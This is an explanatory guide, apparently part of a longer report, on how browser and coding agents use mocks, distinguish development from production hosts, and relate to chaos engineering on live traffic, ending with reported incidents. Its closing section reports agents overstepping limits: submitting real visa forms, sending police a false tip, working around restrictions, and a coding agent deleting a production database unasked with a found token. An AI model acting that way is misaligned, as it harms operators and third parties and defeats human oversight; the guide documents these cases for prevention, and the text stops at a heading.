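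Coding agents also seem to use mocks more than people do. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) examined about 1.25 million commits (saved sets of code changes) from 2025 in 2,168 repositories. Of the agents' commits that changed tests, 36% added mocks, compared with 26% of the others. Agents may work on different kinds of projects, which could explain part of this gap, so the study also compared agents with other contributors inside the same repository. In the 179 repositories with the most agent activity, the median shares were 36% for agents and 28% for others, a small effect by the study's measure. In the 282 repositories with less agent activity, the medians were 27% and 24%, a negligible effect.

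The study counted mocks by searching the names in test code for words such as "mock", "stub" and "fake". This method was correct in 94 of 100 commits checked by hand. It doesn't show whether a mock was a bad choice, so the study supports the claim that agents add more mocks better than the claim that they add too many. Some of the commits attributed to people may also contain unlabeled work by agents.

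The problem is bigger if the mocks are wrong. *Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models and three coding agents on 165 tasks that involved filling in missing mocks in existing tests. On the Python tasks, an average of 86% of the agents' test cases passed, but their invented responses scored only 49% against a reference written by people, on a measure that penalizes wrong and missing responses. Every detail had to match, and the researchers had removed the real dependencies' code and cut off network access. An agent in a browser has an easier job because it can look at one real response before it invents another.

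The same study shows why a success message can't rule out a double charge or a missing audit record. The researchers planted faults in working code, such as calling a payment authorization twice or deleting the call that writes an audit entry. They kept only faults that the tests' ordinary checks missed, so a test had to examine the calls themselves to find them. To check whether a live order went through exactly once, an agent should therefore look at the shop's list of orders, not the thank-you page.

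Mocks can still be useful despite these risks. *MockMaster* (Asif, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) describes handwritten mocks as brittle and limited to a small fraction of a service's possible behavior, and presents a system that generates better ones from the service's specification. The system varies the mocks' responses, including failures. It found 119 distinct server errors across ten benchmark services.

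### When a mock on a live page is harmless

Sometimes a mock is the safest way to test a live page. Suppose the owner wants to know whether the page for the kettle shows the right message when it is out of stock. Setting the real stock to zero would stop sales. The agent can do this instead:

```
set a route:  https://shop.example/api/stock/kettle  ->  {"in_stock": 0}
GET /api/stock/kettle     the mock answers; the page shows "Out of stock"
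remove the route and reload the page
GET /api/stock/kettle     the real server answers; the page shows "In stock"
```

Faking a kettle's stock level as zero in one browser is harmless if the fake data doesn't lead to a write. The agent shouldn't press anything that saves or orders while the mock is active, but pages can also write on their own. A basket page that receives the fake stock level might remove the kettle from a real customer's basket, so it's better to run the test on the product page, preferably in a session that isn't signed in. The agent should then check the request log for anything other than reads. It could also abort all writes from the page as a precaution, but that would block consent and audit records too.

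The pattern has to be narrow. The one above matches a single product on one host, so it can't fake the stock level of any other product or the response to an order. Once the agent has its screenshot, it should remove the route, reload the page and confirm that the real stock level is back.

The agent also has to disclose the mock in its report. It could write, "I faked a stock level of zero in my own browser, and the page showed 'Out of stock'. I didn't change the real stock." If the agent sends only the screenshot, the owner might conclude that the kettle has sold out and order more.

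## Telling a development server from a production host

An agent usually can't see who relies on a server or whether its records are real, so it has to infer both from addresses, names, settings, accounts and data. Any of these can mislead, and the address bar is especially easy to misread because it shows only where the page came from.

### A local page with a live backend

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix the layout of an online shop's settings page. The page runs on the developer's laptop, at `localhost:3000`. Running the shop's database and stock system there too would be a lot of work, so the developer runs only the page and uses the real shop's data.

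Vite, a popular program for serving pages during development, can forward some requests to another server. One example in Vite's *Server Options* sends everything under `localhost:5173/api` to a public website. The developer's version might look like this:

```
server: {
  port: 3000,
  proxy: {
    '/api': { target: 'https://shop.example', changeOrigin: true }
  }
}
```

After changing the layout, the agent ticks "Offer gift wrap" and presses "Save" to check that the button still works.

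```
address bar:          http://localhost:3000/settings
the browser sends:    PUT http://localhost:3000/api/settings
Vite forwards it to:  PUT https://shop.example/api/settings
    the live shop saves the settings and answers:  200
the browser's log:    PUT http://localhost:3000/api/settings  =>  200
```

A broken layout on the development copy of the page would bother nobody, but the page sends its writes to the live shop, so saving the gift wrap option there has turned it on for every real customer. Requiring a login may not prevent this. If the developer signed in through the local page, the browser may have stored the live shop's session cookie under `localhost` and would then attach it to the save.

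Controls inside the browser can also fail to stop the save from reaching production. An allowlist that contains only `localhost` lets the save through. A route that aborts every request to `https://shop.example/**` never matches, because Vite contacts that address from outside the browser. Aborting requests to `http://localhost:3000/api/**` would work, because it stops the save before Vite receives it.

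If the page's script called `https://shop.example/api/settings` directly, the live host would appear in the request log. If Vite's development server forwards the request instead, the agent has to read Vite's configuration file to find the host, which a coding agent can usually do. It shouldn't place a test order to find out, because an order that reached the real shop would cause the damage the check is meant to prevent.

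The agent may have to check more than the forwarding rule. If the rule points to `http://localhost:4567`, where the developer runs the shop's server code, that code could still be connected to the production database. A single page might load photos from the live shop, save orders in a local database and send card payments to Stripe. The agent therefore has to classify each request's destination and the data behind it.

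### Addresses and names

A computer uses a loopback address, usually 127.0.0.1, to reach itself. Such an address suggests a development server but doesn't prove it, because a program on the computer can forward the request, as Vite did. Developers also open tunnels that give a remote database a local address. If the agent runs on the shop's own server, the live shop may be at a loopback address.

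The port number is weak evidence as well. Vite uses the next free port if its default, 5173, is busy, so the page at `localhost:5173` may belong to a different project from the one the agent just started.

Private addresses, such as those that begin with 192.168, work only inside a local network. A production system that employees depend on, such as payroll, may have one. Development servers can have public addresses. Vite, for example, listens only on `localhost` by default, but one setting opens it to the local network and any public address the machine has.

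Cheshire and Krochmal (2013) wrote in *Special-Use Domain Names* (RFC 6761) that users may assume names ending in `.localhost` always resolve to the loopback address. They gave no such assurance for names ending in `.test`, which they said application software should not treat as special. They warned that `.test` names are likely to give different results on different networks because no central authority manages them. For example, `shop.test` could point to a laptop on one network and a shared server on another.

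RFC 6761 doesn't cover words like "staging" or "dev" in an ordinary hostname. A team might turn its staging server into the live one and keep the old name. An agent can reasonably take `staging.shop.example` as a hint, but it should look for other evidence before it saves anything there.

### Settings, accounts and data

The environment variable `NODE_ENV`, a value supplied from outside the program's code, may not show whether a server is in development or production. Node.js advises developers to always set it to `production`, and calls any other value an antipattern because it makes staging behave differently from the live service. On a team that follows this advice, the variable has the same value on a laptop as on the live server.

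Variables that contain a database's address are more informative, but a program can use the wrong ones. *Defense-in-depth guards on destructive database operations* (Pérez Canales, 2026) describes a software project, PROTEA, whose live database had been wiped four times. An audit found two ways this could happen. In one, a developer loads a settings file for a real database and then runs the project's tests, which use that database instead of a disposable one. About 15 of the tests delete and recreate its tables.

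The project now stops such tests if the database has a known name or is at the usual database port on the local machine, unless someone sets a separate variable to override this. This is a good design because it doesn't assume a loopback address is safe.

For some services, the API key is better evidence than the address of whether a request is live. According to Stripe's *API Reference*, the key determines whether a request runs in live mode or in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. Requests with either kind of key can go to `api.stripe.com`. Stripe's *API keys* lists prefixes such as `pk_test_` for sandbox keys and `pk_live_` for live keys. The `pk` keys are safe to expose and often appear in a page's code, so an agent can check one without handling a secret.

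A sandbox key shows only that the payment is fake. The shop might still record the order in its live database, and staff might pack an item that nobody paid for. The live shop might also treat an order from a customer account named "test" as real.

Stripe also lets an account owner tag a key as belonging to an agent. A reviewer then has to approve high-risk actions, such as refunds, before they take effect. The review gives some protection even if the agent mistakes the live account for a sandbox.

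Realistic customer names don't prove that a database is live. The hosting platform Upsun, for example, copies both the code and the database when a developer creates a new branch. Changing an order in the copy doesn't change the customer's real order. But the copy still contains personal data, and if its email settings work, a test could send messages to real customers. An agent should treat the copy as production until someone has removed the personal data and disabled the email. A nearly empty database may also be live, since a new shop may have only three products and no customers.

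A label stored with the data can help, such as the environment name that the web framework Rails records inside the database. In an example from BigBinary's *Rails 5 prevents destructive action on production db*, a developer's settings point to the production database by mistake, and Rails refuses to reload the table structure. *Alternative proposal to prevent destructive actions on production databases*, a post on the Rails forum, suggested comparing the connection's settings with a list of protected ones instead. That would avoid adding a table to the database, but it could miss a production database reached through a tunnel, whose address would not match the list.

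Stored labels can be wrong too. Hashrocket's *Rails 5 saves environment in the DB* notes that restoring a staging or production backup on a development machine can cause a mismatch error, which a developer fixes with one command. A bigger limitation is that Rails checks the label only before operations such as reloading the table structure, so it wouldn't stop an agent from pressing "Save" on the settings page.

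### Preview deployments

A preview deployment is a temporary copy of a site that lets colleagues try a proposed code change. According to Laravel's *Preview environments*, the hosting service Laravel Cloud gives each preview its own web address and, by default, its own database. A team can instead have the preview share the database of the environment it came from.

If a preview is connected to the live shop, deleting a product in the preview deletes it for real customers. Deploying the preview can also change the structure of the live database, even before an agent clicks anything. Removing the preview afterward doesn't remove the data it added.

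The web address doesn't show which option the team chose. The team decides separately whether to share file storage, so a preview with its own database could still overwrite the live shop's product photos.

Secrets can also connect a preview to production. Laravel Cloud no longer copies environment variables into previews, but preview rules created before 13 July 2026 may still copy them. A preview that inherited a live Stripe key could charge real cards even if its database were separate. The hosting settings therefore show much more reliably than the address whether a preview is connected to production.

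### agent-browser's address check

agent-browser checks addresses automatically when it runs saved flows, its recorded browser tasks. In the first version of agent-browser with saved flows, runs could send requests only to public addresses. The agent-browser manual now has rules for local addresses too.

Before agent-browser sends a direct request from a saved flow, and again at every redirect, it resolves the host's name and checks the address. A flow recorded on `localhost` can send the request only to a loopback address. Other names can also resolve only to local addresses, such as a `.test` name or a host on a company's internal network. If the browser reached such a host directly, agent-browser marks the flow "loopback" or "local" and restricts later runs to that kind of address.

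A flow recorded on a public address can't later send direct requests to a local one. If `shop.example` starts to resolve to 192.168.1.20, agent-browser returns the code `address_refused` and sends nothing. This prevents a public site from changing its DNS record to send the agent's requests into a private network. The rules also prevent a flow recorded on a local copy at `shop.test` from going to a public server if that name later resolves to one.

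The check establishes where agent-browser sends the request. It can't establish what happens to the request after that, or who depends on the answer.

| Where someone recorded the flow | Where a direct request may go | What a write could change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `localhost:3000`, with requests forwarded to the live shop | Loopback addresses only | The live shop |
| A payroll system on the company's internal network | Local addresses only | Employees' real pay |
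| A preview at a public address, isolated from live systems | Public addresses only | The preview |

If a request goes through a proxy, the proxy resolves the name, and agent-browser doesn't check the address.

An agent can consult the organization's records to find out who depends on a service. Azure API Center is a Microsoft product for cataloging a company's APIs. Microsoft's *Key concepts* explains that API Center assigns each environment a stage, such as testing or production, and records each API's addresses. Microsoft's *Discover shadow APIs using Dev Proxy* adds that the catalog can show whom to contact about a problem.

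Checking an API catalog is better than guessing from a host's name, but catalog entries can be wrong. In Microsoft's *Add environments and deployments for APIs*, a person types the address and picks the environment from a menu. Some APIs are also missing from the catalog, so a service without an entry may still be in use.

### Local answers from production addresses

An agent can also mistake a test setup for a live system. Microsoft's *How to test agent skills without hitting real APIs* (July 2026) describes Dev Proxy, a program that intercepts requests to real addresses and answers them on the developer's machine. It is meant for testing skills, which are sets of instructions that tell an agent how to do a task.

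In Microsoft's example, testing a skill on 50 scenarios, five times on each of three models, produces at least 750 API calls. If the skill updates or deletes records, these tests would change live data. A developer could replace `https://api.contoso.com/products` with `http://localhost:3000/products` in the instructions, but the model would then read different text than users' agents do, which might change its behavior. Dev Proxy keeps the original address and responds with sample data from a file, and that data resets on every run.

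The agent can't tell from the address whether it has reached the real server. A request to delete a product removes a sample record while Dev Proxy is answering, but deletes a real product after the developer turns Dev Proxy off.

The machine's settings offer some clues. Microsoft's *Troubleshoot network interference* explains that by default Dev Proxy carries all the computer's web traffic and uses its own certificate to intercept it. But a company's security proxy may also use its own certificate before passing requests on to the real servers.

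Even if the agent finds Dev Proxy, some of its requests may be real. Developers list the addresses for Dev Proxy to watch, and traffic to other addresses still passes through it. They can also turn off the system-wide setting, so only programs that follow a particular environment variable use the proxy. The agent's command-line tool might then receive sample data while its browser reaches the live service.

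In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), most models tested considered in a majority of runs whether internet services were simulated, and often described them as both real and simulated in the same run. An agent that can't tell whether a service is real should act as if it is.

### Checking a host before changing anything

An agent can check a host in this order:

1. Load the page without saving anything. List the destinations in the request log, and use the page's code to find where the planned writes would go.
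2. Follow each request beyond the browser. Look for forwarding rules, edited hosts files, proxies and tunnels.
3. Find out what the final server can change, including its database, file storage, payment account and email.
4. Look up who depends on the service, or ask the person responsible for it.
5. Treat the destination as a development server only if the evidence from all of these steps supports that. If any part is live or unknown, treat it as production.

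An agent that has only a browser often can't complete the second and third steps. It can ask the user, "Does the page at `localhost:3000` save to the live shop?" The developer who wrote the forwarding rule probably knows the answer.

Some evidence suggests that coding agents should check their assumptions more often. *Failure as a Process* (2026) sorted the decisive errors in coding agents' failed tasks by cause. It attributed 57.9% to problems with what the agent believed or how it used information, such as acting on an unverified assumption about its environment, and 32.8% to lack of ability. The first category covers much more than mistaken hosts, so these figures don't show how often agents confuse test and live systems.

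Confusion between development servers and production hosts may be fairly rare. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) examined 20,574 coding sessions and found that 2.87% of problem episodes were operational errors, a category that includes checks run against the wrong target and mistakes such as incorrect file paths.

Even a small chance that a host is production can justify asking first. Let *p* be that probability, *L* the loss if the agent wrongly treats the host as a development server, and *q* the burden of asking. If the answer would prevent the loss, asking is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than *q*.

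Suppose a question takes two minutes of the user's time, and repairing the live shop takes eight hours, or 480 minutes. Asking is worthwhile if the chance that the host is production is above 2/480, or about 0.4%. An agent that is 95% sure it has found a development server should still ask, because proceeding without asking would lose 24 minutes on average. These numbers are invented, but real losses can be larger. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) describes a case in which recovering a deleted production database took a day and depended on a copy that the hosting company's support team held.

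The calculation leaves out the risk that many needless questions could lead people to approve things without reading them. But treating an unclassified host as production doesn't require a question before every action. The agent can still read pages and make narrow mocks that can't lead to a write, such as the fake stock level for the kettle, without asking. Before its first write, it can ask what the host is connected to, then record the answer and rely on it until someone changes the forwarding rules, the accounts or the database settings. If the host is live, the agent still needs permission to write to it.

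## How engineers inject failures into live traffic

Some engineers deliberately make requests fail on services that customers are using. They would rather find out on a weekday morning than during a real outage whether the service copes when one of its parts breaks. This is shared interception on a production host, and most of the people it affects don't know about it. The companies that do it keep the harm small by setting limits before the experiment starts.

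### Chaos engineering

Suppose an online shop shows recommendations under each product. If the recommendation service fails, the page should leave that space empty and still let customers buy the product. The code that handles this case runs only when the service fails, so a mistake in it can go unnoticed for months. Engineers can test it by causing the failure themselves, which is called fault injection.

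Chaos engineering is fault injection organized as an experiment. *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, a short statement of the practice that Netflix's engineers cite, sets out four steps:

1. Choose a measurement that shows the system is working normally, such as orders per minute.
2. Predict that it will stay the same in an experimental group and a control group.
3. Introduce a realistic fault, such as a crashed server or a cut connection.
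4. Look for a difference between the groups.

The same text "strongly prefers" experiments on production traffic, because systems behave differently under different traffic and a test copy can't fully reproduce what real users do. It also makes the engineer responsible for containing any damage the experiment causes.

Netflix built a system called ChAP to inject failures into live traffic. *A Platform for Automating Chaos Experiments* (Basiri, Blohowiak and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer who wants to know whether people can still watch videos when the service that personalizes their home page fails. She diverts 0.3% of traffic for 30 minutes. Half goes to servers where every call to that service fails, and half goes to identical servers with no injected failure.

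The paper also explains that testing each service separately isn't enough, because fallbacks that look sensible individually can cause trouble when they run together. Suppose service A calls B, and B calls C. C becomes overloaded and returns errors, and B handles them badly and returns errors too. A then falls back on calling C directly, which adds to the load that caused the problem.

*Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes a later version in more detail. In its example, an engineer tests the bookmark service, which remembers where a viewer stopped watching. ChAP starts two small copies of the 180-server group that calls this service, each with two servers. Netflix's gateway then assigns 1% of active users to the experimental group and 1% to the control group, and adds a header to their requests that routes them to the copy for their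 group. For the experimental group, the header also makes calls to the bookmark service fail. Those viewers lose their place in a film, but they should still be able to play it.

ChAP counts successful and failed video starts in both groups every second, and stops the experiment early if customers are suffering too much. Other limits apply to every experiment:

- ChAP runs experiments only on weekdays from 9 to 5, when engineers are around to respond.
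- All the experiments running at once can affect at most 5% of traffic in any region.
- No experiment can run while Netflix is moving traffic away from a region that has a problem.

Netflix also wrote software that chooses and runs experiments by itself. It skips any service that has no fallback, is on a blocklist kept by engineers, or is known to affect video starts, downloads, logins or sign-ups when it fails. If an experiment fails, the software won't repeat it until a person has looked at the result. This is a useful precedent for agents because people wrote the rules for which experiments may run but don't approve each one. An online shop with similar rules would let the software make recommendations fail, but not payments.

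Even a service's owner can misjudge whether it can safely fail. Some of Netflix's automatic experiments showed that a service was more critical to the business than its owner had intended. The automatic stop can also be triggered by mistake. One faulty device can produce so many errors that the team had to raise the error threshold substantially to avoid false alarms. The stop can also miss a real failure. If videos stop working on one rare brand of television, the total number of video starts may hardly change. The 2019 paper shows that a large company found the practice worthwhile, but it doesn't give a count of experiments that went wrong, so it doesn't show how often they harmed customers.

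Small experiments also work better for large companies. If a shop has 60,000 page loads in ten minutes and 3% lead to an order, an experiment on 1% of those page loads will include about 18 orders. A drop to 15 could easily be chance. A small shop may have to expose more customers or learn very little, so it is often better to test on a staging copy.

Some guidance is more cautious than Netflix's practice. O'Reilly's *Minimize Blast Radius*, a chapter of a book on chaos engineering, warns that any experiment could cause an outage. Microsoft's *Shift right to test in production* recommends limiting chaos engineering to "canary environments", small deployments that receive changes first and have little or no effect on customers. It also says that nothing fully substitutes for production, so the disagreement is mainly about how much disruption to customers is acceptable.

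### What a small percentage does

An operator can inject faults without building anything like ChAP. A rule in the service mesh Istio can abort or delay a set percentage of requests.

Suppose the shop handles 2,000 requests a second, and an operator aborts 1% of them for ten minutes:

```
2,000 requests a second × 0.01 × 600 seconds = 12,000 failed requests
```

If an experiment makes 1% of requests fail at random and a page needs 20 requests, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.99 to the power of 20, or about 82%. The other 18% of page loads have at least one failed request.

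Netflix avoids this by choosing users instead of requests. The table compares the two methods, assuming that users are equally active, failures are independent and nothing retries.

| What the rule aborts | Failed requests | Page loads with at least one failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% of requests, chosen at random | 12,000 | About 10,900 of 60,000 |
| Every request from 1% of users | 12,000 | 600 of 60,000 |

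Limiting injected failures to 1% of users spares the other 99%, but the page wouldn't work at all for that 1% if all their requests failed. ChAP therefore fails calls to only one service, so those users lose one feature.

The percentage also doesn't show which kinds of requests fail. If one request in 200 is an order, about 60 of the 12,000 failures are orders. An operator who only wants to test missing product photos needs a narrower rule that applies only to photo requests.

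The damage also depends on how quickly someone notices a problem. Here, 20 requests fail every second. Netflix's main monitoring data was typically five minutes old, so 6,000 requests would fail before anyone saw a sign of trouble. ChAP therefore uses a separate, faster data source.

The percentage is easy to get wrong. Istio's scale runs from 0 to 100, so a value of 0.1 affects 1 request in 1,000. KodeKloud's *Istio Service Mesh*, a set of training notes, describes the same value as 10%. An engineer who relied on those notes would inject a hundredth of the failures they intended, and might conclude that the shop handles a serious fault well. Another KodeKloud exercise aborts 50% of requests, which is fine on a practice system, but on the live shop almost no page that needs 20 requests would load intact.

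When a rule injects faults on the calling side, Istio turns off its timeouts and retries for that rule. Suppose the mesh normally retries a failed request twice and each attempt has an independent 1% chance of failing, so all three attempts fail only once in a million requests. During the experiment the mesh doesn't retry, so customers may see far more errors than a real fault with the same failure rate would cause.

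The safest live experiment affects only a test account. Istio's *Fault Injection* uses a sample bookshop, adding a seven-second delay between the reviews service and the ratings service only for a user named jason. The reviews service waits up to ten seconds for ratings, so jason's page should load slowly but completely. Instead, the reviews are missing because the product page waits only three seconds for them, retries once, and times out after six seconds in total. Each timeout looked reasonable on its own, but the test showed that they were incompatible, without causing an error for any other user.

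### Copying live traffic to a test version

Engineers can also test a new version of a service by mirroring live requests to it and discarding its replies. *What is Traffic Mirroring?* (2026) describes using this method to try a new system under real load before switching to it, and to inspect traffic without slowing the original requests. Customers receive only the old version's replies, so a bug in the new version can't show them a wrong page.

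Microsoft's *Shadow Testing*, which uses another name for the same technique, lists "zero impact" on production as an advantage. That holds only if the test version can't write to anything real. Suppose both versions of the shop's order service use the same live payment account:

```
POST /api/orders           the live version charges the card and answers:  201
                           the customer sees the thank-you page

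POST /api/orders (copy)    the test version charges the card and answers:  201
                           Istio discards the reply
```

Mirroring live traffic sends a copy of each request to a second version of a service. If both versions charge the customer, someone who orders one kettle pays for two and sees only one order. A deployment guide on GitHub gives a similar warning about mirroring a payment service, and suggests replacing the payment provider with a mock. An idempotency key, which lets the provider recognize a repeated request, would help only if both versions sent the same key.

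Posta, in *Advanced Traffic-shadowing Patterns for Microservices With Istio Service Mesh*, describes several ways to isolate a test version of a service that receives copies of live requests. Engineers can send its writes to mocks, which fake the responses and leave live data unchanged. They can give it a separate database, either a disposable one or a copy kept up to date with production. They can also mark the copied requests and have every service undo the changes they cause. With this last method, one service that ignores the mark can leave false records behind, and Posta recommends it only for tightly controlled deployments. The copied requests also carry customers' names and addresses into the test system, so someone has to decide whether to filter them out.

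Istio's defaults make mirroring easier to get wrong than aborting. If an operator leaves out the percentage, an abort rule aborts no requests, but a mirroring rule copies all the traffic. An agent that assumed both rules had the same default could copy every order to a test version when it meant to copy none.

### AI systems that plan experiments

Language models can now do much of the planning. *LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering* (Kikuta, Ikeuchi and Tajiri, 2025) describes ChaosEater, which runs the whole cycle for systems built on Kubernetes, software that manages groups of servers. Its models define what the system should withstand, write and run the tests, and change the system to fix weaknesses. The researchers tried it on a small system and a larger one, and human engineers and language models judged the results.

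*ChaosEater* (2025), an earlier paper about the system, reports that the system completed reasonable cycles at low cost but was limited to development environments. The system could fix problems only by changing Kubernetes configuration files, and its ability to find weaknesses was limited. This is evidence that models can plan and run these experiments on a test system, but not that they can choose a safe group of customers or recognize when to stop.

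Most of the newer research injects faults into the agents instead. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) simulates production faults to test how well agents cope when their tools fail. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) corrupts communication between agents that work in teams, and notes that some faults are too rare or too unsafe to study by waiting for them on a live system. Engineers can use such tests to help decide whether an agent is reliable enough to run experiments, but the agents in these tests don't run experiments on a service with customers.

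Agents can already inject faults into a single browser session. *playwright-network-chaos-mcp* gives them four tools, one each to return an error, add a delay, block a resource or drop a connection. Each tool then checks whether the page shows the expected message. An agent can use them to test a shop's error handling with little effort and without touching other customers' traffic, although requests from the session can still change live data.

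One of its suggested prompts has the agent drop an order "mid-flight" and see if the user gets an error. The tool's description doesn't make clear whether the server receives the order before it is dropped, so an agent would have to find that out before using the tool on a live site.

### Agents as first responders

During a real outage, changing live traffic may be the quickest repair. An agent might send customers to a backup service, or reject some requests so the rest get through. In December, Stevens (2026) reported in *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* that agents were helping smaller teams find the causes of outages and patch faster. Engineers disagree about how much such agents should do before calling a person.

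Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, argues that an agent should respond first and page an engineer only when it can't solve the problem. Companies set their alerts to ignore small warning signs so that engineers aren't woken for them. An agent could investigate thousands of these signs, such as a 3% slowdown, before any of them leads to an outage. Tane wants the agent to deliver its fix as a pull request, a proposed code change that an engineer accepts or rejects, though his diagram of the process also allows automatic fixes. He suggests starting with read access and one noisy alert, then comparing the agent's conclusions with the engineers' for two weeks. He is building a company around this idea.

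Hochstein (2026), who co-wrote both of the Netflix papers, replied the next day in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*. He expects agents to fix many outages, which they can only do if they have permission to change the live system on their own. He worries about an outage that is too complex for the agents, where they try to fix it, make it worse, and only then call someone. The engineers would have to separate the original fault from the effects of the agents' changes, possibly while the agents kept making more.

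In the chain of services described in Netflix's 2017 paper, an agent that saw errors from B might send A's requests straight to C, as the bad fallback did. If the errors continued, it might send more.

Much of the disagreement is about whether an agent can tell when a problem is beyond it. Tane's plan depends on this, and Hochstein doubts it because agents can behave in ways their operators don't expect. His argument is a prediction, and the recent case he cites is a security incident, not a failed repair. Still, it's a good reason to prefer the cautious version of Tane's plan, in which the agent has read access and proposes pull requests. The repair then has to wait for an engineer, but a mistake by the agent won't make the outage worse unless the engineer accepts a bad fix.

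Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes a setup close to that cautious version. Claude is the first responder when the company's systems for building and testing code fail, and it posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. In one case, 44 tests had stopped running, and Claude traced this to a setting someone had turned on that morning. A person turned it off, and three minutes later Claude confirmed that the error rate was back to normal. Claude usually submits its fixes as pull requests.

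Anthropic uses a separate agent to monitor new features and raise or lower the share of live traffic that gets them, using the permissions of the engineer who created it. The agent does more than propose a fix, but the engineer decided in advance what it could adjust. Anthropic sells Claude and doesn't report how often Claude's diagnoses were wrong, so its account is better evidence that the arrangement is practical than that it is safe.

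### Agreeing on limits first

Netflix's practice is a good argument against banning agents from ever failing live traffic. It also shows where the authority comes from. Before anyone's request fails, people have agreed on the fault, the group, the hours and the conditions for stopping. For the shop, an agreement could be as short as this:

```
question:     Does the product page still work without recommendations?
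fault:        fail calls to the recommendation service
group:        1% of visitors, with another 1% as a control group
time:         Tuesday, 10:00 to 10:10
stop if:      more than 5 product pages show an error
leave alone:  orders, payments, logins
owner:        the engineer on duty, who can stop it at any time
```

With this approved, an agent could start, monitor and stop the experiment without asking about each step. It would need a new approval to run the experiment until 10:30 or raise the group to 2%, even if the first ten minutes went well.

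A request such as "check that checkout copes when payments fail", by contrast, gives the agent a goal but doesn't mention failing anyone else's payment. The agent can do this by mocking an error in its own browser on a test copy. If that isn't realistic enough, it can propose a live experiment with limits like these, but it shouldn't set a rule at the gateway just because the task seems to call for one.

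## Reported incidents of agents confusing test and live systems

Agents have filed false forms, deleted databases and broken into companies' systems on live hosts, often during work that was supposed to stay in a test environment. None of the incidents described here involved a network mock or route, or an agent's change to a proxy, gateway or name server, so they are evidence only by analogy. They show what agents do when they are wrong about a system or don't check, but not how often a mock does damage.

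Harm from a mocked network response would be hard to recognize. If invented settings overwrite a shop's real ones, the server logs a signed-in user saving a form, and if a fake error leads to a second charge, it logs a customer paying twice. The rule that creates the mock disappears when the browser session closes, so the owner may never connect the damage with the agent.

### Forms sent to real government sites

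The reported incident most similar to a failed mock involved visa applications. In *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, Cross (2026) reports that an Anthropic model was asked to fill in a practice version of a government form. When the practice page failed to load, or the model closed it, the model went to the US State Department's live site and submitted incomplete applications.

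*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) cites a State Department official who counted one application in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. The article doesn't mention the practice form, so that detail comes only from Cross, who writes for a small news site.

A practice form, like a mock, stands in for a real service. If either is missing, the agent's request may go to the real server. An operator can guard against this by blocking the live host before the test starts. Then, if the practice form fails to load and the agent tries the real site, it gets an error instead of submitting a visa application.

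On 18 July, another Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. The model's task was to make up and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic's report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), says the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions."

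The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, but the page didn't include a description. According to Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026), a spam filter caught the tip before it reached detectives.

Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. If so, it misjudged what the form would do, not which site it was on. A ban on "anything destructive" left the model to judge whether submitting a form would be harmful. An instruction not to send any write requests would have prohibited submitting the tip without requiring that judgment.

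Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms as one of four categories of behavior. The others are running commands on a server through a software flaw, working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or fee, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool. Anthropic attributes most of these cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude looks for a way around the obstacle when it can't complete a task as given. That explanation fits the visa applications better than the police tip, where the model faced no obstacle.

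Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behavior. This is a heavy restriction, but it makes sense for tests that don't need real websites.

### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. In April 2026 it lost its production database to an agent that was working on staging. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. The events happened in this order:

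1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment.
2. It ran into a credential mismatch and couldn't continue.
3. It decided to delete a volume, the storage that holds a database, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. Nobody had asked it to.
4. To do this it used an access token it had found elsewhere. Someone had created the token for managing web domains.
5. It sent Railway one request, which deleted the production volume and its backups. This took nine seconds.

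The founder, Jer Crane, published his account under the name lifeof_jer, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He blamed both the agent and "systemic failures" at two vendors. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the resulting outage lasted 30 hours. The day after the deletion, according to Good Morning America, Crane said that he had been in touch with Railway's chief executive and that the data was back.

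The model was partly to blame. When Crane asked the agent to explain what it had done, it wrote that it hadn't verified anything and had run a destructive action without being asked. A model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of why it acted, but in this case the agent's actions support its account. It could have reported the mismatch and waited, which would have delayed the work by a few minutes.

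The token's broad scope made a bad guess much more damaging. According to PointGuard AI's *AI Agent Deletes Production Database in Nine Seconds and Apologizes*, the token came from an unrelated domain-management task, yet it could delete a database. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, also traces the failure to the agent's production-level access. If the token had worked only for domains, Railway would have rejected the request. Even when an agent finds a token that works, it may not have permission to make the request.

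Railway's API also contributed, because it carried out the deletion without a confirmation step and the same call removed the backups. Crane wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. He suggests typing the volume's name, or approval by text message or email. Typing the name wouldn't help much, since an agent can do that too. Approval through a separate channel is better, provided the agent can't read the user's messages.

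The model decided to delete the storage, but a narrower token or a real confirmation step would probably have prevented any damage. Both fixes are also easier to check in advance than a model's judgment. This incident is less like interception than the visa case, because the agent deleted storage directly and didn't alter any traffic. But a route with no host in its pattern can similarly affect production when it was meant only for staging.

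### Replit's failed freeze

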